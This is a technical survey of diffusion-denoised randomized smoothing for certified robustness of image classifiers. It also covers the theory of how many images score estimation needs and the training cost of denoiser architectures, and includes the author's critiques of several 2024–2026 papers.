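*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* traces the problem to the estimate of the noise. ("Covariate shift" means that a classifier's inputs in use differ from those in training.) A noisy copy is x + σz, and the one-step denoiser subtracts σẑ, where ẑ is the network's estimate of z. The result is

x̂ = x + σ(z − ẑ).

The classifier therefore receives the clean image plus σ times the error in the noise estimate. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew with σ, both in ℓ2 and in LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images.

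Even a perfect score would leave some of the error that the paper calls "misestimation", because the noisy value doesn't determine the clean one. In the earlier two-value example with σ = 0.5 and y = 0.3, the best estimate is 0.834 even when the clean value is +1. A sharper denoiser could produce an image that looks more like a photograph, but it might not match the original.

### Training the classifier on difficult noise

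Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned classifiers on ordinary denoised images. The covariate-shift paper looks for harder ones, with the objective

minimise over φ: E[ max over z of ℓ(f_φ(x̂(z)), label) ],

where φ stands for the classifier's parameters and ℓ is the classification loss. A true maximum over all possible noise would be useless, since some noise turns a cat into a dog. The algorithm instead starts from a random z, computes the gradient of the loss through both the classifier and the denoiser, and moves every component of z by a small step η in the direction that raises the loss. It then trains the classifier on the denoised result. Most of the experiments take a single step, with η = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The denoiser stays fixed, and certification still needs only one denoiser call per copy.

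This method is closer to ordinary adversarial training than the paper suggests. The denoiser receives only the sum x + σz, so changing z by Δ has the same effect as moving the image by σΔ. With σ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the step moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.8, which is more than any radius in the table below. Salman, Yang and colleagues trained smoothed classifiers on adversarially shifted images in 2019. The new method may work because, like theirs, it trains the classifier against the kind of shift that the certificate covers.

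The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for a ResNet-110 behind the diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues used.

| Fine-tuning of the classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| on random denoised images | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| on adversarial noise | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain at radius 1.0 comes from fine-tuning of any kind, and the adversarial step adds another 4 points. The test used 500 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

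The MNIST results look too good, and a mistake in scale could explain them. At σ = 1.0, the paper reports that an unmodified classifier certifies 80.4% of digits at radius 2.25 when a diffusion model denoises its inputs, compared with 33.5% for the best listed classifier trained for smoothing. Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, and the paper doesn't state which scale it uses for MNIST. If the experiment added noise on the −1 to 1 scale without halving the radius, the stated 2.25 would be about 1.1, where the best older methods certify around 90%.

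### Leaving out images that have lost their class

At high noise, the denoiser sometimes turns a training image into a picture of another class, and training the classifier to give that picture its old label teaches it the wrong label. Jang and Kim's method, FT-CADIS, makes several denoised copies of each training image (four on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet) and trains only on those that the classifier currently labels correctly. If there are none, it uses the copy with the highest score for the right label. When the classifier labels every copy correctly, the method also perturbs the copies adversarially and trains on the worst case.

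Both restrictions matter. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, plain fine-tuning on all denoised images gave 54.4% accuracy at radius 0 and 17.3% at radius 1.5, while FT-CADIS gave 48.1% and 23.7%. The loss at radius 0 is understandable because FT-CADIS discards misclassified images, including difficult ones that are still recognisable. When Jang and Kim applied the adversarial loss to every image, accuracy at radius 0 fell to 11.2%, little better than guessing.

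On ImageNet, FT-CADIS updates 0.9 million of the classifier's 87 million parameters, about 1%. It uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. Fine-tuning took 8.4 GPU-days, compared with 11.2 for updating all the parameters. This saves only 25% of the time because every training step still has to run the denoiser and the whole classifier. On CIFAR-10, the method updates the entire classifier.

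The two fine-tuning papers share one setting, a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. At radius 1.0, FT-CADIS certified 38.3% of test images and adversarial noise certified 46.6%. But plain fine-tuning in the covariate-shift paper also beat FT-CADIS, at 42.8%, so the difference may come as much from training details and the choice of test images as from the methods.

### Several runs and a vote

Xiao and colleagues' DensePure method leaves the classifier unchanged and takes a majority vote over 40 random denoising runs for each noisy copy. If there are two labels and each run gives the right one 60% of the time, one run per copy gives a radius of 0.25 at σ = 1. The majority of five runs is right 68% of the time, which raises the radius to 0.48.

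Voting can also amplify errors, since if each run is right 40% of the time, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) observed both effects in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* when they reran DensePure on 250 ImageNet pictures. At σ = 1.5, going from one run to five raised certified accuracy at radius 0 from 40.0% to 45.6%, but lowered plain accuracy, which also counts correct answers too uncertain to certify, from 58.0% to 55.2%.

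DiffSmooth, from Zhang and colleagues, denoises each noisy copy of the image once, adds fresh noise to the result several times, and takes a majority vote over the classifier's labels. In their timings, classifying the copies took about a fiftieth as long as denoising them, so five votes per copy would increase the total time by only about 8%.

Shpilevskiy and colleagues object that DiffSmooth relies on "much stronger assumptions" than ordinary smoothing, but they don't say what those assumptions are. The certificate need not depend on any stronger assumptions, because the theorem from Cohen and colleagues allows a random base classifier, and a local vote that produces one label per noisy copy can count as part of that classifier.

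The next table compares the certified accuracy of four methods on ImageNet, in per cent. All four use the same 552-million-parameter denoiser, but the classifiers and the number of test images differ. The adversarial-noise experiment used only σ = 0.5 and 1.0, while Carlini and colleagues and FT-CADIS also used 0.25.

| Method | Classifier | Denoiser calls per copy | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
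|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | BEiT-large, 305M | 1 | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| DensePure | BEiT-large, 305M | 400 | 500 | – | 67.0 | – | – |
| FT-CADIS | ViT-B/16, 87M | 1 | 1,000 | 71.9 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 39.4 |
| adversarial noise | BEiT-v2 base, 87M | 1 | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |

Comparisons within a paper are more reliable than those between rows. DensePure gained 7 points at radius 1.0 over the one-step method as run in the same paper. Adversarial fine-tuning gained 10 points over the same classifier without fine-tuning, though on only 100 images. Fine-tuning therefore looks like the better choice for a defender who can change the classifier, since it adds no computation at certification time, but it isn't available to a customer who can only query someone else's classifier.

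### Guided denoising as a chain of private steps

In ordinary smoothing, the denoiser works from a single noisy view of the original image. Shpilevskiy and colleagues spread the same amount of information over many views, so that later views can build on earlier ones.

They measure information with differential privacy, a theory of how much a random procedure's output reveals about its input. In the Gaussian version, a step has privacy level μ if telling the original image from the attacked one by the step's output is at least as hard as telling a standard normal distribution from one shifted by μ. Adding noise of level σ to an image that an attacker has moved by r gives μ = r/σ. When several steps look at the image, the squares of their levels add up. Two looks with noise of √2 σ each therefore reveal as much as one look with noise of σ:

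r²/(2σ²) + r²/(2σ²) = r²/σ².

The method starts from pure noise and takes 20 denoising steps. In each guided step, the network estimates a clean image x̂₀ from the current noisy one, and the algorithm replaces that estimate with

(1 − s) x̂₀ + s x,

where x is the real input and s is 0.8 or 0.9. The sampler combines this with the current image and adds fresh noise, which partly hides the contribution from x. The network chooses how much fresh noise to add to each pixel, so nobody knows the privacy cost in advance. A "privacy filter" keeps a running total for each pixel and stops the guidance before the total exceeds 1/σ². Later steps never consult the original and so can't reveal any more about it. The whole chain has level r/σ, just like ordinary smoothing, and the usual formula for the certified radius applies.

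The printed algorithm sets the initial budget to 1/σ, but the proof uses 1/σ², so an implementer should follow the proof. At σ = 2, the printed value would allow twice the permitted total and invalidate the certificate.

The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0, in per cent, with BEiT-large as the classifier. In the last row, the method stops when the budget runs out and finishes with a single denoising step.

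| Method | Denoiser calls per copy | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-step denoising | 1 | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure, 5 votes | up to 100 | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| adaptive | 20 | 58.8 | 40.8 | 27.6 |
| adaptive, 5 votes | up to 100 | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |
| adaptive, one-step finish | up to 20 | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |

At σ = 1.0, the extra steps bring no benefit. At higher noise, the one-step finish gains 4 to 6 points over one-step denoising and roughly matches DensePure with far fewer calls. Shpilevskiy and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which the guided process reaches a less noisy image, but the network adds content that was not in the original, so a blurry dog may become a detailed cat. With 250 pictures, differences of a point or two mean little. The researchers also tuned the adaptive method at two of the three noise levels, which may favour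 it slightly.

### What one certificate costs

The number of denoiser calls is the number of noisy copies times the calls per copy. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured, denoising 10,000 noisy copies of a single ImageNet picture would take about 9 minutes with one-step denoising (10,000 calls), 3 hours with the 20-step adaptive method (200,000 calls) and 61 hours with DensePure in its full form (4 million calls).

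Jang and Kim report about 4 minutes per ImageNet image with 10,000 copies, using eight RTX 3090 cards, and about 9 minutes per CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 copies, using seven RTX 2080 Ti cards. They don't say whether these times are for one card or for all the cards working together. The CIFAR-10 time seems to be for one card, because they certified all 10,000 test images at three noise levels. That would have taken about six months if all seven cards had needed 9 minutes for each image, but about 27 days if each card had worked on a separate image. If the ImageNet time is also for one card, each copy takes about 24 milliseconds, and certifying 1,000 images at three noise levels takes 200 GPU-hours.

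The defender can shorten certification without weakening the guarantee by stopping sampling early. The ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a number of copies fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a bound that stays valid however often the defender checks it, so sampling can end as soon as the answer is clear. Lin and colleagues tested a 2024 method of this kind by Václav Voráček on classifiers trained on noise. It reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, and certified accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. These classifiers had no denoiser, but with one, using fewer copies would reduce denoiser calls in the same proportion.

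Another option is to remove the separate denoiser. The Robust Representation Consistency Model (rRCM), published in 2025, trains a network to give similar internal representations to neighbouring points on a diffusion model's path from a clean image to noise. Fine-tuning then turns the network into a classifier. It classifies each noisy copy in one pass, without producing a denoised image, and the usual vote and certificate still apply. However, the defender can no longer use an off-the-shelf classifier, which is the main convenience of denoised smoothing.

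### Replacing the noisy copies with a formula

Laplace-bridged smoothing, which Lin and colleagues published in 2026, avoids running the classifier on noisy copies at all. It runs the classifier once on the clean image and calculates how its internal features would change under a very small perturbation. It then assumes that they change in proportion under the full noise:

φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + Jε,

where φ(x) stands for the features and J is the table of their derivatives. Under this assumption, the classifier's raw class scores are approximately Gaussian, centred on the scores for the clean image. A further approximation, the Laplace bridge, converts that Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The method draws 100,000 lists from it, counts how often label A has the highest probability, and puts the count through the usual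 confidence bound and radius formula.

Drawing these lists is much faster than running a network. Certification took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer without a suitable graphics card, the certification time for one CIFAR-10 image fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

Evidence in Lin and colleagues' paper contradicts their claim that the method preserves formal guarantees. The confidence bound covers only the chance error in sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the classifier's real behaviour under noise. A theorem in the paper bounds the error of the Laplace bridge when the scores vary little, but it does not bound the error of the linear approximation, and the certified radius accounts for neither error. The linear approximation is meant for small perturbations, whereas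 noise of σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 28.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, the reported certified accuracy of the new method is 85.4% at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1.0. Ordinary sampling with 100,000 noisy copies of each image gives 8.4% and zero. A radius of 1.0 requires a vote share of at least 97.7%, which sampling would almost certainly detect. If both results are for the same network, as the set-up implies, the new method's claimed vote share is wrong for practically every image certified at that radius, or about three-quarters of the test images.

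The method appears to measure mainly the classifier's confidence on clean images. Training on noise makes a real smoothed classifier far more accurate, yet it slightly lowered this method's reported accuracy. The method's output may be useful as a quick score, but it isn't a certificate in the sense of Cohen and colleagues.

### Certificates without noise

A classifier can also have a guarantee built into its structure. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses a 1-Lipschitz network, in which moving the input by some ℓ2 distance moves the output by at most the same distance. In the simplest case, the network outputs one number, and its sign decides between two labels. If the output is 0.8, no perturbation shorter than 0.8 can change the sign, so the certified radius is 0.8. With more labels, comparing the predicted label with each other label gives a radius, and the certified radius is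 the smallest of these. A single pass gives both the label and the certificate without sampling, so there is no risk of error from an unlucky batch of samples.

It is hard to build a network that satisfies this limit and still classifies well. LipNeXt uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Ordinary training updates would make the matrices non-orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues use updates that are very nearly rotations and correct the small accumulated errors once per pass through the data. To combine information from neighbouring positions, the network shifts some of its features sideways or up and down. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

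On CIFAR-10, a version with 512 million parameters classifies 92.7% of clean images correctly and certifies 81.7% at radius 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. It works without a denoiser, but its training data include images generated by a diffusion model. FT-CADIS classifies fewer clean images correctly (88.7%) but certifies 80.3% at radius 0.25 and 68.4% at 0.5.

The gap is much wider on ImageNet. At radius 1.0, the largest LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, certifies 22.4%, while FT-CADIS certifies 60.1%. Part of the difference comes from training data, since the FT-CADIS classifier first trained on 2 billion captioned images and LipNeXt trained only on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues leave training on datasets like that to future work.

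The best argument for them is that their accuracy is still rising with size, whereas earlier Lipschitz networks soon stopped improving as they grew. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. But on the full dataset, doubling the network from 1 to 2 billion parameters added only 1.3 points, so size alone is unlikely to close a gap of 38 points.

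## How many images score estimation needs, 2020 to 2026

The diffusion models in these experiments learned their scores from 50,000 training images for CIFAR-10 and about 1.3 million for ImageNet. Trained networks can denoise images they have never seen, even though worst-case statistical theory suggests that these datasets are far too small, because the number of images required can grow exponentially with the number of pixel values. In much of the recent theoretical work, researchers have tried to explain why the networks succeed.

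### The score of a finite training set

Denoising score matching averages its loss over n training images, x₁ to xₙ. A network that minimised this average perfectly would learn the score of a world in which only those n images exist, all equally likely. By Tweedie's formula, its denoiser would return a weighted average of the training images:

x̂(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) and the weights add up to 1.

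Suppose each image is a single number and the training set contains only 0.2 and 0.6. For a noisy value of 0.5, the denoiser returns 0.42 at σ = 0.5, because either training value could easily be the original. At σ = 0.1 it returns 0.593, and at σ = 0.05 it returns almost exactly 0.6, the nearest training value.

In high dimensions, the usual smoothing levels are small relative to the distances between images. If one CIFAR-10 training image is noised at σ = 0.5, a second training image at the median distance of 18 from it typically has a weight smaller by a factor of e^648, since 18²/(2 × 0.5²) = 648. Even an unusually similar image only 5 away would have a weight about e^50 times smaller. The denoiser with the lowest possible training loss therefore returns the original image almost exactly.

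A smoothed classifier has to label new images, and the same denoiser does harm on those. Suppose a new image shows a cat, the nearest training image is a dog at a distance of 10, and the next nearest is a cat at 11. If these two training images are 12 apart, about 96% of the new image's noisy copies at σ = 0.5 are closer to the dog. The denoiser would then give the base classifier a clean photograph of a dog nearly every time, and the smoothed classifier would certify the wrong label, "dog", with a radius of about 0.9.

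*Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing* (Wibisono, Wu and Yang, 2024) describes the same problem in image generation. A generator that uses the exact score of the training set needs no training, but it can only reproduce the training images.

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, calculated when this memorisation begins, using methods from statistical physics. As the noise level falls, the Gaussian bumps around the training images stop overlapping, and the denoiser commits to one of them. For Gaussian data with variance v in each of k directions, their criterion says that avoiding this at noise level σ takes about

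n = (1 + v/σ²)^(k/2)

training images. A median distance of 18 between CIFAR-10 images corresponds to a total variance of about 162. If that variance were spread evenly over all 3,072 directions, the formula would give about 10^128 images at σ = 0.5. If it were confined to 30 directions, it would give about 2 × 10^20. Real images are not Gaussian, so these figures only illustrate the scale. Biroli and colleagues also tested their theory on subsets of real datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that it held there. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) likewise finds that for data on a low-dimensional surface, the required number grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface instead of the ambient dimension.

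Both calculations assume that the network fits the training-set score exactly. A network that fits it less closely can do better with fewer images.

### What an error in the score costs

Since an error in the score becomes an error σ² times as large in the denoised image, the one-step denoiser's average squared error is the unavoidable error of the posterior mean plus

σ⁴ E‖ŝ(y) − s(y)‖².

where ŝ is the estimated score and s the true one. More training data can reduce only this added part. The factor σ⁴ is 1/256 at σ = 0.25, 1/16 at σ = 0.5 and 1 at σ = 1.

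The unavoidable part of the denoising error depends on how many directions of the image the noise leaves uncertain. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* shows that this error equals σ² times the average trace of the best denoiser's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives. The trace is roughly the number of directions in which the denoiser preserves its input. If the best denoiser preserved 30 directions of a CIFAR-10 image and discarded the rest, its squared error at σ = 0.5 would be 0.25 × 30, or 7.5, compared with 768 for the noise itself.

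Image generation requires a more accurate score estimate. The same paper bounds the error in the learned distribution of clean images by summing the avoidable denoising error over all noise levels, weighted by 1/σ³. An error at σ = 0.01 counts 125,000 times as much as an equal error at σ = 0.5. A smoothed classifier with one-step denoising uses the score only at its own noise level, so a theorem about generation may require far more accuracy than certification needs.

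### Worst-case rates

Wibisono and colleagues asked how accurately any method can estimate the score of clean data from n samples. They assume that the distribution has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and that its score changes at a limited rate from place to place. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest squared error that a method can guarantee for all such distributions falls as

n^(−2/(d + 4)).

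The score of a kernel density estimate with Gaussian bumps of variance h achieves this rate, given a safeguard where the density is tiny. The random error is about 1/(n h^(1 + d/2)), which shrinks as the bumps widen because they average over more images. But wider bumps also blur the distribution, which adds an error of about h. The two errors balance when h is about n^(−2/(d + 4)).

With d = 3,072, cutting the error to a tenth would take 10^1,538 times as many images. This figure describes a rate, not the number of images actually required, because the proof holds d fixed while the number of images grows. Wibisono and colleagues leave open the problem of proving a rigorous bound when the dimension grows with the number of samples.

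An estimator can reach this rate without memorising its training data. *Differentially Private Score Estimation with Applications to Score-Based Generative Models* (Gao, Hung and colleagues, 2026) constructs a differentially private estimator, whose output depends little on any one training example. For a fixed level of privacy and the same smoothness, its error falls as n^(−2/(d + 4)), up to logarithmic factors.

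In *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023) studied neural networks instead of Gaussian bumps. They measured the error in the distribution of generated images by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the density of clean images has smoothness s (roughly, s derivatives), the error falls as n^(−s/(d + 2s)), which is nearly the best rate that any method can guarantee.

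Oko and colleagues' result is less encouraging for photographs than their title suggests. "Optimal" means that no other method does better in the worst case, and the worst case is still very bad unless s is comparable to d. They also assume that the density is bounded above and below on the whole cube of possible pixel values, which would make random static as probable as a photograph to within a constant factor. Real images occupy a tiny part of the cube. The paper also extends the theory to data on a low-dimensional plane, where the exponential dependence on d disappears.

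### Rates that depend on the intrinsic dimension

Several papers from 2026 replace the plane with more realistic shapes. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that clean images lie on a smooth curved surface of intrinsic dimension k (written d in the paper). The density on the surface must be bounded above and below and have smoothness β. The surface must also have positive reach, the distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. A sphere's reach is its radius, and a surface with sharp bends has a small reach.

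Under these assumptions, a network of suitable size that minimises the training loss has a squared score error, averaged over noise levels, that falls as

n^(−2β/(k + 2β)).

The ambient dimension no longer appears in the exponent, but the rate is still slow. With β = 1 and k = 30, the error shrinks as n^(−1/16), so reducing it tenfold requires 10^16 times as many images. Low intrinsic dimension alone therefore does not explain the success of networks trained on a million images.

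The bound also multiplies the rate by d^(2γ + k + 2), where d is the ambient dimension and γ is 1 in this example if the reach is at least 1. For CIFAR-10 this factor is 3,072^34, or about 10^119. Ignoring the other constants, about 10^1,897 images would be needed to bring the bound below 1. The true error may be much smaller than this upper bound, but the bound cannot explain why 50,000 images are enough.

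*Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett, 2026) drops the assumptions of a smooth surface and a bounded density. It shows that the error, measured as the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true distributions, falls at about n^(−1/k) for a suitable definition of the intrinsic dimension k.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the effect of intrinsic dimension directly. They used BigGAN, an existing image generator that turns 128 numbers into a picture, and left either 10 or 100 of those numbers free while setting the rest to zero. They generated pictures of basenji dogs, soap bubbles and goldfish, shrank them to 28 × 28 pixels, and trained diffusion models on 1,000 to 10,000 of them. The models trained on pictures with 10 free numbers had a substantially better Fréchet inception distance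 than those with 100 at every training size, and their advantage grew slightly with more pictures.

This supports the idea that intrinsic dimension matters, although the pictures with 100 free numbers were presumably also more varied in other respects. The experiment is weaker evidence about the rate, because every model trained for 50 passes over its data. The model with the largest training set therefore also received more updates, about 7,800 compared with 780 for the model with the smallest.

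*Score Approximation for Diffusion Models on Arbitrary Low-Dimensional Structures* (Mu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large enough network can represent the score of any distribution confined to a bounded region, however jagged. The network covers the data with small balls and uses one module per ball. An error of ε requires about ε^(−k/(M + 1)) modules, each of size about d^M, where M is a whole number that the designer chooses. With k = 30 and M = 1, reducing the error tenfold takes 10^15 times as many modules. With M = 5 it takes only 10^5 times as many, but each module has a size of about 3,072^5, or 3 × 10^17. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on a given number of images would find it.

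### What changes at a fixed noise level

Smoothing typically uses σ between 0.25 and 1. Noise of that size makes estimation easier because adding Gaussian noise makes any density smooth, however irregular the clean distribution was. Wibisono and colleagues show that, at a fixed noise level, the squared score error falls as 1/n in any dimension, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of images. Ten times as many images therefore give roughly a tenth of the squared error.

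The difficulty is now in the constant, which contains the factor (α² log n/σ²)^(d/2), where α measures the spread of the clean data. Even if the quantity in brackets were only 2, the factor would be about 10^462 for CIFAR-10.

Wu and Cai (2026), in *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions*, reduce the exponent from the ambient to the intrinsic dimension. They assume that clean data lie on several flat subspaces of dimension at most k, which can represent separate classes of image. Within each subspace, the tails can be no heavier than a Gaussian's, but the density need not be smooth or bounded. For k of at least 2, the squared score error at noise level σ is then of order

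1/(n σ^(k + 2)),

again apart from logarithmic factors. This expression hides the spread of the data. If the data have spread r in each direction, matching the units and multiplying by σ⁴ gives an avoidable denoising error of order (σ²/n)(r/σ)^k.

For k = 30 and noise σ at half the spread r, (r/σ)^k is about a billion. If the variance of CIFAR-10 were confined to 30 directions, r would be about 2.3, and the factor would be about 10^20 at σ = 0.5 and 10^11 at σ = 1. More noise makes the score much easier to learn but destroys more of the image. These are upper bounds for an estimator that Wu and Cai designed for their proof, so a neural network might need far fewer images.

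The next table shows how many times more images each bound requires to make the error ten times smaller. It uses d = 3,072, k = 30, s = 2 and β = 1, and ignores logarithmic factors.

| Result | Measure of error | Rate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wibisono and colleagues, clean data | squared score error | n^(−2/(d + 4)) | 10^1,538 |
| Oko and colleagues | total variation | n^(−s/(d + 2s)) | 10^1,538 |
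| Chakraborty and colleagues | Wasserstein distance | n^(−1/k) | 10^30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | squared score error | n^(−2β/(k + 2β)) | 10^16 |
| Wu and Cai, fixed σ | squared score error | 1/n | 10 |

The last row is the most relevant to smoothing. It indicates that more data would help a lot, but doesn't give the number of images a defender needs to begin with.

### When there are enough data but not enough time

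These results cover the number of images needed, not the computing time. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (Min Jae Song, 2024) shows that learning a score can take an infeasible amount of computation even when the data contain enough information.

The proof uses distributions called Gaussian pancakes. The data follow an ordinary Gaussian in every direction except a secret one, along which they bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers. Polynomially many samples in d are enough to identify the secret direction, but Song's method finds it by brute-force search over all directions, which is impractical in high dimensions.

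Song proves that an efficient and sufficiently accurate score estimator could be used to tell pancakes from an ordinary Gaussian efficiently. Other researchers had shown that doing so would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard and that post-quantum encryption relies on. An ordinary residual network with the right weights could represent the pancakes' score, so the difficulty is in learning it.

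The theorem rules out any efficient method that works for every distribution in a class containing the hard pancakes, but it doesn't show that photographs belong to such a class. No efficient test can tell hard pancakes from pure noise, whereas photographs have edges, textures and objects that are easy to detect. Song leaves open which assumptions would exclude the pancakes and still describe realistic data.

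The usual smoothing noise would also erase this kind of structure. One of Song's illustrations has layers a sixth of a unit apart. Adding noise with σ = 0.25 reduces the ripple in the density to less than a trillionth of the density's average height. The score of a plain Gaussian is then an almost perfect estimate, so a denoiser can ignore the layers with practically no loss of accuracy.

### Why trained networks do better

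The 2023 paper on harmonic representations gives the best direct evidence that networks can learn more than their training images. It trained denoisers on sets of 1 to 100,000 face photographs and compared their errors on training and test images. With 1 or 10 photographs, the networks did well on the training images but had high test error at every noise level, as expected from a denoiser that returns memorised pictures. With 100,000, the training and test errors were practically the same at every noise level.

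They then trained pairs of networks on sets with no photographs in common and had both networks generate faces from the same random starting image. When trained on up to 100 photographs, each network produced near-copies of its own training images. At 1,000, the faces still resembled training images but were distorted in places. At 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble their closest training images. The two networks had evidently learned almost the same score from different data.

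This agreement shows that the result no longer depended much on which photographs the network had seen. It doesn't prove that the score was correct, since two networks of the same design can make the same mistake. To check for such mistakes, the researchers used artificial images for which the best possible denoising method is approximately known from theory. On images made of smooth regions with smooth outlines, the networks came close to the best possible performance. On other artificial images that varied in only a few directions, the networks left some noise in unnecessary wave-like patterns along outlines and in flat regions. The networks thus have a built-in bias that suits photographs but not every low-dimensional distribution. Faces are also a narrow subject, so estimating the score for a collection as varied as ImageNet may take more than 100,000 images.

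Convolutional networks process small neighbourhoods and apply the same weights everywhere, which is one likely source of this preference. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), Kamb and Ganguli suggested in 2025 that these two properties determine a diffusion model's ability to generate new images. The properties could also reduce the need for data. The CIFAR-10 training set has only 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, but it contains 39 million overlapping 5 × 5 patches of 75 values each. A network that learns about patches therefore has far more examples of a much simpler object, and it can combine patches from different images into a new picture.

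A restricted network can also need fewer images because it cannot fit the training-set score exactly. George and Macris (2026), in *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score*, calculated the effect for a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. They generated data by mapping k random Gaussian numbers linearly into d dimensions and then applying a fixed nonlinear function. They derived exact formulas for the training, test and score errors in the limit where the data dimensions, number of samples and network width grow in proportion.

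If the surface is nearly flat, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows only linearly with its intrinsic dimension k. In an earlier paper from 2025, George and colleagues found linear growth with the ambient dimension for the same type of network. Real datasets are at least of that order, with about 16 training images per pixel value in CIFAR-10 and about 8.5 in ImageNet. George and Macris found that low intrinsic dimension helps less when the surface is curved, as the set of real images presumably is. Their network is also much simpler than those used for denoising, and it learns each noise level separately.

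Stopping training early can also prevent memorisation, even in a network large enough to memorise its training set. Bonnaire and colleagues reported in 2025 that the training time before a diffusion model starts to memorise grows in proportion to the number of training images, while the time it needs to produce good images stays about the same.

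## Network architectures and the cost of training on large images

Lee's first proposed remedy for the difficulty of estimating high-dimensional scores was a better architecture. Lee's own network, NCSNv2, builds on RefineNet, a convolutional network that combines image features from several resolutions. Image-generation networks have since improved a great deal, and some of the newest need a small fraction of the computation their predecessors did. Their designers judge them mainly by the images they generate, so it is less clear how much they would improve a smoothed classifier.

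### What the 2021 U-Net cost to train

The usual ImageNet denoiser for randomized smoothing is Dhariwal and Nichol's U-Net. A U-Net shrinks the image in stages, processes the small version and enlarges it again. Skip connections carry fine detail from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage.

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol report the compute used to train the version that takes a class label. It has 554 million parameters, two million more than the version used for smoothing. Training took 1.98 million updates on 256 images each and used 916 V100-days, or about two and a half years on a single Nvidia V100 card. Each card processed 6.4 images a second, 36% of its theoretical speed. The same training would have taken 1,333 V100-days with their first, unoptimised code, which processed 4.4 images a second.

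Salman and colleagues trained a small ImageNet denoiser on squared error in about 1.5 V100-days. Training the U-Net took more than 600 times as much compute, so one large score network doesn't save training compute over a separate small denoiser for each noise level. But it denoises far better, and the defender doesn't have to train it because someone else has already trained and published it.

Image quality improved much less in the second half of training than in the first. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) of the generated images fell from 12.21 after 250,000 updates to 5.74 after one million, and then to 4.59 after two million. FID doesn't show whether the last million updates also improved one-step denoising.

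Dhariwal and Nichol also trained a pair of diffusion models that needed less compute, one to generate a 64 × 64 image and the other to enlarge it to 256 × 256. The pair reached an FID of 4.93 after 110 V100-days of training. But the second model takes a clean small image as input alongside the noisy large one, and a defender has no clean image of any size. The defender could first denoise a shrunken copy of the noisy image, but errors in the denoised copy would then pass to the second model.

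### How the cost grows with resolution

A convolution does the same computation at every position, so the total is proportional to the number of pixels. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples it. Each time a U-Net halves the width and height, a quarter of the positions remain, so the network can double its number of features, which quadruples the computation per position, without increasing the layer's total. Dhariwal and Nichol's networks, which differ somewhat in size, processed 74.1 images a second at 64 × 64, 24.8 at 128 × 128 and 6.4 at 256 × 256, which roughly fits a fourfold increase in computation with each doubling of width and height.

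A transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a token. In its attention layers, every token collects information from every other token, so the number of pairs is the square of the number of tokens. A 256 × 256 image has 16,384 tokens and 268 million pairs with 2 × 2 patches, but only 256 tokens and 65,536 pairs with 16 × 16 patches.

The rest of a transformer layer processes each token separately. If each token has 768 numbers, a standard layer with 256 tokens uses about 6% as much computation on pairs of tokens as on everything else, but with 16,384 tokens it uses 3.6 times as much. In total, the small patches need about 280 times as much computation.

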